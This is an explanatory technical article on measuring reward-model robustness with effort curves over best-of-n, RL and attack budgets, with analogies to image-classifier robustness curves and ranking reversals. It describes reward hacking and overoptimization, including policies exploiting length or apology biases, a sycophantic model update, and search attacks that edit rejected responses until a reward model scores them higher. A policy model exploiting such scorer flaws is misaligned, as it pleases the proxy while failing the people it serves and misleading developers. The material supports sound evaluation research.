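# Reporting reward-model robustness as effort curves instead of single-budget scores

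## What an effort curve for a reward model shows

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers use the scores to train language models and to pick the best of several responses, often on tasks where no fixed rule separates good responses from bad ones, such as summarizing a post or advising a user. A reward model is robust to the extent that its scores stay useful when a training run, a selection procedure or an attacker optimizes hard against them. An evaluator can report robustness as a single number, measured at one level of effort, or as an effort curve, which plots the outcome for one reward model against the amount of effort. The argument for curves comes from research on image classifiers, where the ranking of two models can reverse as images are perturbed more.

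### Reward models and true reward

Reward models commonly learn from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people which of two summaries of the same Reddit post was better, and collected about 65,000 such judgments. They took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained the result to lower the loss

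−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ),

where x is the post, y₁ the summary that the person chose, y₀ the other summary, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen summary's score pulls ahead of the other. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use the same kind of loss and call it standard.

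The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A 3 from one reward model is therefore not comparable to a 3 from another. Comparing the models requires an external measure, the true reward, which is the quality that a reward model should track.

Researchers measure true reward in several ways. Stiennon and colleagues paid people to judge it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and short programs, and marked each answer right or wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second, larger reward model in place of people, because human labels cost too much for the many measurements a curve requires. All of these measures are substitutes for true reward to some degree. *Optimizing the Score, Losing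 Sight of the Task* (2026) calls true reward an idealization, and Gao and colleagues concede that their setup misses one source of error, the gap between the labels and what people intend.

### Two uses, and why both search for errors

The language model that produces the responses is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted the penalty β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] from each score, where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was partly meant to keep the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

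Best-of-n changes no weights. It draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Both procedures maximize the score, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. Best-of-n is the simplest case. If we rank the starting policy's possible responses to a prompt by score, from position u = 0 (lowest) to u = 1 (highest), the position of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. Gui and colleagues point out that at n = 64, about half of the selections come from the top 1% of scores. An error confined to that top 1% barely changes an average over all responses, but it can determine about half of what best-of-64 returns.

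Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the policy, which may then produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Tamber and colleagues treat the policy as an adversary that adapts to the reward model.

The errors can be ordinary. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit also shortened the summary, the reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, so the model was biased towards length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score responses containing apologies highly. A policy can raise its score from such a model by apologizing more.

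*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how optimizing against an imperfect reward model usually improves true reward at first, after which true reward often falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Overoptimization is the stage at which the two diverge. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human judges. They optimized policies to different strengths against an early version of their reward model and asked people to compare the summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preference.

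Nathan Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. In overfitting, performance improves on training examples but gets worse on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the score even on fresh prompts, but the score has stopped tracking the goal. The lecture also describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The update made the model agree with nearly anything users told it. By Lambert's account, a reward signal built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards, and the offline benchmarks had looked good.

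### Measuring the budget

The horizontal axis of an effort curve shows the budget, which is the amount of optimization or attack. Studies of reward models measure it in at least five units, and conversions between these units are often rough or missing.

For best-of-n the natural unit is n. Many studies convert n into KL divergence, a measure of how far a new policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. For a new policy q and a starting policy p it is the average, over responses y drawn from q, of log[q(y)/p(y)]. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies are 0 nats apart. For best-of-n the usual formula is

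KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

It follows from the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ above. Under that density, the average of log u is −1/n, so the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Average position of the selected response, n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The scale is logarithmic, so distance becomes expensive. Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 responses per prompt to reach about 10 nats.

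*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although the literature had long treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. For any n, the most the best-of-n policy can do is always give the better answer, which puts it log 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the starting policy. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit. The bound is close when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is usually true for paragraphs of free text but doubtful for yes-or-no questions.

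The formula for best-of-n KL depends only on n, so two reward models at n = 64 have the same computed KL. Plotting a best-of-n curve against KL instead of n therefore only rescales the axis.

In reinforcement learning, the most direct unit of effort is the training step. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no KL penalty. Policies trained for the same number of steps can also drift by different amounts. Tamber and colleagues found less drift per token in policies trained against reward models hardened by adversarial examples than in policies trained against an ordinary one. Comparing such policies at equal steps is therefore different from comparing them at equal KL. KL also doesn't put reinforcement learning and best-of-n on one scale. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL before true reward peaks, about ten times as much in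 Lambert's summary of the experiments. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward.

The effort of a direct attack can be measured in edits or in model queries. Tamber and colleagues start from a response that people rejected and alter it in up to 512 steps, stopping once it outscores the response that people chose. At each step the search scores 256 candidate texts, so an attack that runs to the limit makes at most 512 successive rounds of edits and about 131,000 queries. The number of edits matters to an attacker who must keep the text close to the original, and the number of queries matters to one who pays for each call to the reward model.

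### Two vertical axes

Effort curves for reward models come with two kinds of vertical axis, and the word "robust" reads differently on each.

One kind of effort curve plots the attack success rate, the share of attacked examples on which the attack fools the reward model within the budget. The curve never falls as the budget grows, because an attack that succeeds within 50 steps has also succeeded within 500. A more robust reward model has a lower curve, so a given success rate requires a larger budget. Test designers can also choose where the curve starts. Tamber and colleagues removed every prompt on which any of their reward models already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, so all their curves start at zero.

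The other kind of effort curve plots true reward under optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that the best score a policy can obtain from the reward model cannot fall as the policy's budget expands. True reward has no such guarantee and may rise, level off or fall. The more robust reward model has a higher curve, a later peak or a gentler decline after the peak, though one model need not have all three. A reward model can also avoid a decline and still be useless. If it scored responses at random, it would never overoptimize, but its curve would stay flat at the starting policy's level for every n.

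A good result on one axis does not guarantee one on the other. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which studies reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, lists them as separate criteria. "Adversarial resistance" means that optimized token strings should not inflate the score of invalid reasoning, and "optimization alignment" means that a policy trained on the score should become more accurate. The edited responses that Tamber and colleagues print are mostly garbled text that a policy would rarely produce by itself, so a high attack success rate does not show how soon ordinary training would go wrong.

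### One score is one point

Rank accuracy, a common score for reward models, is the rate at which a reward model scores a correct or preferred response above an incorrect or rejected one. It has no explicit budget, but it corresponds to the n = 2 point on a best-of-n curve. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the reward model's rank accuracy on that prompt is A. Two draws are both correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), so best-of-2 returns a correct answer with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)A. With p = 0.5 and A = 0.75, this is 62.5%. Rank accuracy doesn't determine the curve at larger n, which is consistent with the finding in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to policies of different quality.

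A single larger budget has the same problem, because it still measures only one point on the curve. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a training method for reward models, compares its model with several others by best-of-n, using a large reward model as the true reward. On one of its two policies, several of the other models level off or decline beyond a KL of 2 nats, while the proposed model keeps rising. By the formula, 2 nats is about n = 19, so a test at n = 16 would have ended just before that range. Tamber and colleagues warn that a small attack budget can make robustness look misleadingly strong.

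In an invented example, the starting policy is right 50% of the time. Reward model A raises this to 60% at n = 4 but only 52% at n = 256, while reward model B raises it to 55% at n = 4 and 63% at n = 256. A ranks first at the smaller budget and B at the larger, and both rankings are correct for their budgets. Reducing the whole curve to one number can bring the problem back, because the average over budgets, the value at the largest budget, and the smallest budget at which performance fails some threshold may each rank a different model first. The claim to test is that the choice of budget or summary can change which reward model is ranked most robust.

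There is little direct evidence for this claim on reward models, and no published study appears to rank a large set of them by full curves under adversarial attack. The relevant studies mostly had other aims, such as predicting overoptimization or testing a defense. Some, like that of Gao and colleagues, optimize against a reward model while a second model simulates true reward. Others, like that of Gui and colleagues, reuse fixed pools of answers that a checker has already marked correct or incorrect. Tamber and colleagues attack reward models directly, editing rejected responses until they outscore the chosen ones. These studies' budgets and vertical axes do not convert into one another, so their results can be compared in direction but not pooled into one estimate of how often rankings reverse.

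## Evidence from image classifiers: rankings that reverse with perturbation size

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes. Small changes to the pixels, often invisible to people, can make it choose the wrong class. A classifier is robust if such changes rarely succeed. Researchers who compared the robustness of classifiers found that the ranking could depend on how large a change they allowed.

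### The robustness curve

The usual measure of the size of a change is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 on this norm lets an attacker move every value by up to eight steps. Another measure, the ℓ2 norm, is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed treating robustness as a function of the limit, ε. Their robustness curve for a classifier f is

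R(ε) = P( some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y ),

where x is an image drawn from the data and y is its correct label. R(ε), the robust error, is the share of images that some change of size at most ε can make the classifier get wrong. At ε = 0 it equals the ordinary error rate. It cannot fall as ε grows, because every change within a small limit is also within a larger one.

The definition refers only to whether a fooling image exists, not to an attacker. Determining this exactly is usually infeasible for complex networks, so evaluators run an attack and count the images on which it succeeds. An attack can miss a fooling image, but every one it finds is real, so the measured error is a lower bound on the true error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, recommends a binary search on each image for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds. The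 curve's height at ε is then the share of images whose smallest limit is at most ε.

### Two classifiers that trade places

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) begins with a toy example of two classifiers that both separate the data perfectly. The first has a smooth boundary that passes within ε of half the points and stays more than 2ε from the rest. The second has a wavy boundary that lies between ε and 2ε from every point. When perturbations are limited to ε, the first classifier has a robust error of 0.5 and the second has a robust error of 0. At a limit of 2ε, the first classifier's error is still 0.5, but the second's rises to 1.

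They then proved more generally that, for any two disjoint, finite sets of limits, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has lower robust error at every limit in the first set and the other has lower robust error at every limit in the second. The main text omits the word "finite", but the proof covers only finite sets, which is enough for any real experiment.

The construction needs only points on a line, with class 0 on the left, class 1 on the right and a wide gap between them. Classifier A cuts the line at the left edge of the gap and classifier B cuts it at the right edge, so both classify all unperturbed points correctly. Under attack, A misclassifies class 0 points near its cut, and B misclassifies class 1 points near its cut. Because the two groups can be spaced independently, the two error rates can rise alternately as the perturbation grows. In an invented example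 with seven points, A's cut lies 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 units from the four class 0 points, and B's cut lies 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 units from the three class 1 points.

| Limit | Robust error of A | Robust error of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/7 | 1/7 | A |
| 2 | 2/7 | 1/7 | B |
| 3 | 2/7 | 3/7 | A |
| 4 | 4/7 | 3/7 | B |

A tester who chose limits 1 and 3 would find A better at both, while one who chose 2 and 4 would find B better at both. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how often real classifiers behave this way.

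### Five classifiers on CIFAR-10

For evidence on real data, Risse and colleagues used five classifiers that other researchers had released for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. All five use the same small network but differ in their training. The table gives their robust error on all 10,000 test images at three ℓ∞ limits.

| Training method | What the method does | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
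|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | Ordinary training, with no defense | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AT | Adversarial training: trains on images that an attack has altered | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | Minimizes an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change could cause | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR+AT | Pushes class boundaries away from the training images, combined with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
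| MMR-UNIV | Pushes boundaries away in two norms at once, aiming at robustness in all of them | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Among the four defended classifiers, AT ranks first at a perturbation limit of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. KW ranks third at 1/255 and first at both 4/255 and 8/255. All three limits are ordinary choices, since CIFAR-10 papers typically test at 10/255 or below.

The reversal between AT and KW is much larger than the sampling error, which is about half a percentage point on 10,000 images. AT leads by 5 points at 1/255 and trails by 11 and then 19 points at larger perturbations. AT's last place at 8/255 is less certain because it depends on a one-point difference. The table includes only one trained network per method, and the developers optimized the networks against different limits, so the ranking applies to these five networks and is weaker evidence about the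 methods in general.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had earlier found a similar reversal between two well-known defenses. PGD-AT is a form of adversarial training, and TRADES balances ordinary accuracy against stability under attack. TRADES was more accurate under attack at a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). A test at only the conventional limit of 8/255 would miss this reversal. At that limit, TRADES was 56.8% accurate under one standard iterative attack, and PGD-AT was 48.3% accurate.

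Testing at a single perturbation limit was nevertheless the norm. Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for one limit, five for a few limits, and five for a full range. Three of the last five studied randomized smoothing, which gives a guaranteed safe distance for each image, so plotting the full curve takes almost no extra work. Reporting has improved unevenly since then. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reported full curves, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still found studies using incompatible measures, with some reporting an attack success rate at one limit and others a median perturbation size.

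### The limit as a training target

Testing at a fixed perturbation size can also distort training. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for MMR+AT classifiers on four datasets. For two of these, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the developers had trained the classifiers for a perturbation limit of 0.1, and the slope of the curve changed at about that size.

One explanation is that training had moved the class boundaries only just past the limit. Such a classifier would score well in a test at 0.1 but could be much weaker slightly beyond it. Risse and colleagues write only that the change of slope "could be" a sign of overfitting to the limit, and they did not report the same change for the other two datasets. A full curve can reveal this kind of overfitting, though it does not prevent it, while a test at the training limit would miss it.

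The same risk would exist for reward models if a benchmark fixed one budget, say best-of-16. Developers could tune a reward model to do well at n = 16 with no assurance that it would also do well at n = 64.

### Larger comparisons from 2026

RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard for defended classifiers, ranks them at a single reference limit on perturbation size using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten perturbation sizes for 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet (a larger collection of photographs), using 1,000 images per classifier. Across these sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five ranks under the ℓ2 norm, and all 10 ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

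Counting rank changes somewhat exaggerates the instability. At the ℓ2 reference limit of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 classifiers have robust accuracies (one minus robust error) between 64.2% and 65.8%. With 1,000 images, the sampling error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so a classifier in that group can move several ranks by chance.

Other reversals are too large to be noise. At the same reference limit, a classifier trained only against ℓ∞ attacks has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms at once. The second classifier overtakes the first at larger limits. Scionis and colleagues rank classifiers by the area under the whole curve, and by that measure the second is slightly ahead.

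Under ℓ∞, the norm that developers most often train against, only one pair of classifiers had curves that crossed beyond the reference limit. Most of the ℓ∞ reordering on ImageNet must therefore happen at smaller limits, or at limits so large that nearly every classifier fails. So for the most heavily studied kind of attack, testing beyond the reference limit would seldom have changed which of two classifiers ranked higher.

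To draw the curves, Scionis and colleagues ran minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image. They combined several attacks and kept the best result per image, with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Tripling the queries hardly changed the area ranking. The order stayed the same in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and the exceptions were a tie and a few local swaps.

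A second kind of budget is the effort an attacker spends searching within a fixed perturbation limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plotted this separately, as accuracy against the number of attack iterations or queries. A defense that withstands 100 iterations is more resistant than one that fails after 10, even if accuracy eventually falls to zero for both.

Search effort mattered far more in a study of classifiers that mostly had no defense. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for use in larger systems. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and attacked 994 images with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25. They varied only the length of the attack, from 10 steps to 200. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under the short attack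 and 8.4% under the long one, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 points between the two.

Across the 42 encoders, survival under the short attack had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the points lost under the long one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The short test therefore did not predict which encoders would collapse, though this does not make its ranking worthless. For 11 of the encoders, Huang and colleagues list accuracy under a standard attack at 10 and at 100 steps. The two rankings agree at about 0.85, and 8 of the 55 possible pairs swap places. Some of the swaps are large. ConvNeXt-Small leads ResNet-18 by 55.5% to 39.8% at 10 steps but trails it by 28.0% to 38.1% at 100.

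The study also explains why survival is a poor warning sign. The margin is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for the nearest rival, and the attack succeeds when the margin reaches zero. Huang and colleagues divide every quantity by the drop in margin that a linear extrapolation from the original image predicts. The margin left after k steps is then

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ,

where λ is the original margin, κ is the amount by which a single real step falls short of the prediction, and ρ is the further drop that the k-step attack achieves beyond the single step. Only ρ depends on k. The survival rate records whether m is positive and discards the rest, so two encoders with equal survival can have very different values of ρ. A large ρ after 10 steps suggests that a longer search will find more. Its median for each encoder had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss.

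This is useful when long attacks take too much compute to run on every encoder. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the largest ρ would catch 11 of the 17. Choosing those with the best short-attack survival would catch 5, about as many as choosing at random.

Huang and colleagues also tested four encoders with a built-in defense, and unlike the undefended encoders, none did worse at 200 steps than at 10. *RobustBlack* (2024) similarly found that giving transfer attacks, which build the altered image on a substitute model, five times as many iterations raised their success against robust models by only about one to three points. These results and the stable area rankings of Scionis and colleagues suggest that extra search mostly reorders models that lack a defense. Most reward models have had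 no adversarial training, so they are probably more like the undefended encoders.

### What carries over to reward models

The first difficulty for the analogy is that perturbation size limits the input, whereas search effort depends on the attacker's algorithm. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defense with a reported accuracy of 48.4% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. With the limit unchanged, tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy to 26%. Running 250 iterations cut it to 10%, and further iterations made no difference. A curve over iterations would have levelled off there, and readers could have mistaken 10% for the defense's true accuracy under attack. Repeating the attack from new starting points then cut accuracy to 7%, and repeated runs of a different attack cut it to zero.

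Most budgets for reward models measure search effort, so an effort curve describes a reward model together with a search procedure. A report that omits the procedure is incomplete. Best-of-n is the simplest case because the starting policy and n fully determine the procedure. KL divergence looks more like perturbation size, but the usual KL curves show the policies that one algorithm reaches, not the worst policy at each distance. The robustness curve for an image classifier does show the worst image at each perturbation size. The argument that a single budget can mislead still holds despite this difference, because Huang and colleagues found reversals with the perturbation limit held fixed.

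Whether two curves cross can also depend on the unit of the horizontal axis. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, switching norms only stretches the robustness curve horizontally, by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights, so two classifiers' curves can stretch by different amounts. Risse and colleagues constructed two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. Converting n to KL cannot remove a crossing between best-of-n curves, because it rescales them all identically. In reinforcement learning, where drift per step varies, curves that cross when plotted against training steps may not cross when plotted against KL.

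The vertical axis raises another problem, because robust error can only rise with ε, while true reward can rise and then fall. Rankings can still reverse when curves are not monotone, and curves that change direction can cross in more ways. But some methods developed for classifiers rely on monotonicity and fail for true reward. Binary search for the budget at which a model fails assumes that there is only one such budget, while a true-reward curve can pass through the same level twice. Scionis and colleagues also describe a shortcut in which an evaluator rejects a new classifier after an attack that uses few queries if its curve already lies below an established classifier's, since more queries can only lower it further. A true-reward curve that starts lower may rise later, so an early result is not enough to reject a model. Both methods still work for attack success rates, which never fall.

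Classifier curves and best-of-n curves also differ in where they start. Two classifiers usually have different error rates at ε = 0, so some reversals reflect a classifier that is accurate on clean images but fragile under attack. Best-of-1 returns a random response regardless of the reward model, so all best-of-n curves for the same policy and prompts start at the same true reward. A reversal between two of these curves must come from how the reward models select responses.

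The last difference concerns the correct label, y, which the definition of robust error keeps fixed on the assumption that a small change leaves the right class unchanged. For images, researchers can check roughly how far that assumption holds. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two from different classes were 0.27 apart in ℓ∞, far more than the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.03. A conflict for that pair begins at half the distance, where an attacker can move both images to the same midpoint. For traffic signs, the smallest distance was 0.07. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, if necessary by turning the picture into a real example of another class.

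No edit distance is comparably safe for text. Inserting "not" is a single edit that can reverse a response's meaning, and the small human edits that Stiennon and colleagues collected made summaries better. Curves avoid this problem when a checker or human judges measure true reward again at every budget, because they don't rely on old labels. Direct attacks that edit a rejected response have this problem unless someone judges the edited response again. Otherwise, the attack success rate may include some responses that deserved their higher score, and the overcount could grow with the number of edits allowed.

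## Theory: why the better reward model can change with the budget

Rankings of image classifiers reversed because different classifiers were weak at different perturbation sizes. In best-of-n, a response's position in the score ranking plays the role of perturbation size. Raising n shifts the selection towards the top of the ranking, so a reward model that orders most responses well but misjudges the ones it scores highest can do better than another model at small n and worse at large n.

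### The curve as a weighted average

For one prompt, let Q(u) be the average true reward of the responses at position u in the score ranking, where u runs from 0 to 1 as before. On tasks with right and wrong answers, Q(u) is the share of correct responses at that position. Q is flat for a reward model that scores at random, while for a perfect one it is 0 up to some position and 1 above it.

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the winner's position arises because the other n − 1 responses all rank below u with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n can be the winner. Weighting Q by this density gives the expected true reward of the selected response:

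V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues developed this framework in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), and Gui and colleagues credit them with it. The effort curve is the plot of V(n) against n. For a set of prompts, the same formula holds with Q averaged over the prompts.

The formula uses only the order of the scores within each prompt, so any rescaling that preserves this order leaves the curve unchanged. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four responses to one prompt, the best of which has quality 0.90. If a judge gives all four the same score, selection is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, however well the judge's scores agree with quality across prompts.

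The density also shows which part of the ranking matters at each budget. The winner comes from the top fraction δ of the ranking with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. At n = 64, it comes from the top 1/64 about 63% of the time, from the top 3/64 about 95% of the time, and from the bottom 90% about once in 850 selections. As a rule of thumb, the result at budget n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the same weighting, n·uⁿ⁻¹, for training a policy that will later run under best-of-n, and finds that average responses contribute almost nothing to the update.

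### Rank accuracy is the n = 2 point

At n = 2 the density is 2u, which gives the top 1% of the ranking only about 2% of the weight. If a share p of the responses to a prompt is correct, the formula for best-of-2 given earlier can be turned round:

rank accuracy = (V(2) − p²) / (2p(1 − p)).

Within one prompt, this equals AUROC, one of the standard metrics that *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses to evaluate models that check answers.

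The conversion is valid for individual prompts but not for averages across prompts. For example, best-of-2 with a perfect reward model is correct 99% of the time on a prompt with p = 0.9 and 19% of the time on a prompt with p = 0.1, an average of 59%. Putting that average and the average p of 0.5 into the formula gives a rank accuracy of 68%, although the true figure is 100%.

### Two invented reward models that trade places

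The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real reward model. Half of the responses in the pool are correct. Reward model A has Q = 0.35 in the lower half of its ranking and 0.65 in the upper half. Reward model B separates good from bad more sharply but has a fault at the very top. Its Q is 0.214 in the lower half, 0.8 from there to the 99th percentile, and 0.1 in the top 1%. The integral gives

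V_A(n) = 0.65 − 0.30 × 0.5ⁿ

V_B(n) = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.586 × 0.5ⁿ.

| n | A, share correct | B, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 73.6% |
| 6 | 64.5% | 75.0% |
| 16 | 65.0% | 69.6% |
| 24 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 64 | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| 256 | 65.0% | 15.3% |

B's rank accuracy is 78% and A's is 65%. B's performance peaks at n = 6, the two perform equally at n = 24, and A performs better at every larger budget. From n = 56 onwards, choosing a response at random would work better than using B.

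Rank accuracy barely reflects the fault in B. A repaired version of B, with Q = 0.2 in the lower half and 0.8 throughout the upper half, has a rank accuracy of 80%, two points higher than B's. At n = 256, the repaired version is right 80% of the time and B is right 15%.

The ranking of two reward models can reverse without either curve falling, so neither model has to be overoptimized. Suppose reward model C is good only at spotting the worst responses, with Q = 0 in the bottom fifth and 0.625 above it. Reward model D is good only at spotting the best, with Q = 0.9 in the top tenth and about 0.456 below it. Both start at 50%. C leads by 60% to 54% at n = 2, but D overtakes it at n = 5 and leads by 82% to 62.5% at n = 16. Large budgets favor the model that is better at recognizing the best responses.

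### When the curves cannot cross

For the same prompts and policy, the best-of-n curves of two reward models, A and B, start at the same point, which limits how they can cross. Let D(u) = Q_A(u) − Q_B(u) be the gap between the two models at position u. Since the curves agree at n = 1, D averages to zero over the whole ranking.

Now suppose D changes sign only once, at position c, so that B is better below c and A is better above it. Because D averages to zero, subtracting a constant from the weight changes nothing:

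V_A(n) − V_B(n) = n ∫₀¹ D(u) · (uⁿ⁻¹ − cⁿ⁻¹) du.

Below c both factors are negative, and above c both are positive. The integral is therefore positive for every n above 1, and A leads at every budget. The curves can cross after n = 1 only if D changes sign at least twice. The same argument works for a fixed pool of answers sampled without replacement, with ranks in place of positions.

In the first example, A is better in the lower half, B is better from the median to the 99th percentile, and A is better again at the top. That makes two sign changes and one crossing. More generally, the sign-counting argument that Gui and colleagues use for single curves also applies to D, so k sign changes allow at most k − 1 crossings after n = 1.

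When D changes sign exactly twice, the ranking of the two models can but need not reverse as n grows. The model with the better top end has the higher V(n) once n is large enough, so the curves cross only if that model is behind at n = 2. If it is ahead at n = 2, it leads at every budget above 1. An evaluator can check this by estimating Q for both models from labelled answers, although the estimate is least reliable at the top, where few responses fall.

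### How often one curve can turn

The effect of drawing one more response explains the shape of a single curve. The extra response changes the outcome only if it outranks the current best, and the gain is then the difference in Q between the two positions. For the selection to jump across position u, the current best must lie below u, with probability uⁿ, and the new response must lie above it, with probability 1 − u. Gui and colleagues add this up over all the rises and falls in Q:

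V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

For model B, the increment is 0.293 × 0.5ⁿ − 0.007 × 0.99ⁿ. The first term is the benefit of avoiding the lower half of the ranking, and it halves with each added response. The second is the risk of picking a response from the faulty top 1%. The increment is positive up to n = 5 and negative from n = 6, so the curve starts to fall long before most winners come from the top 1%.

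Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove a shape theorem, that the best-of-n curve V(n) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, neither does V(n), so any real decline in a best-of-n curve proves that true reward falls somewhere as score rank rises. If Q rises and then falls, V(n) has a single peak or declines from the start, and the first budget at which an extra response stops helping is the best budget overall. The proof resembles Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have sign changes.

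Khalaf and colleagues state a broader result, that the curve has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward. That would leave four shapes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. The result is too broad. Their proof uses a sign-counting theorem that requires a fixed function, but applies it to one that changes with the budget. A small change to model B gives a counterexample. If the top 0.01% of its responses were all correct, its curve would peak at 75% at n = 6, fall to 18% at n = 256 and climb to 99% at n = 50,000. When Q changes direction at most once, the four shapes are the only possible ones.

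Q averaged over many prompts may change direction several times even when it has a single peak on each prompt, for example if easy prompts peak low in the ranking and hard ones peak high. Stopping testing at the first decline is therefore safe only when the averaged Q has one peak.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a case where the reward model had a known fault. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the reward model's score, except in a chosen fraction of top-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the score rose. As n grew, best-of-n first raised true reward and then lowered it. When the fault affected only the top 5% of responses, a softened selection rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring responses did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50.

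### What a finite pool cannot show

If two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their results can differ only when the winner comes from that fraction. Gui and colleagues turn this into a bound on the unseen tail:

|V(n) − V′(n)| ≤ range × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) ≤ range × n × δ,

where the range is the distance between the lowest and highest possible true reward, or 1 for right-or-wrong answers. A fault in the top 0.1% can change the result at n = 16 by at most 1.6 percentage points. At n = 1,000 it can change it by up to 63.

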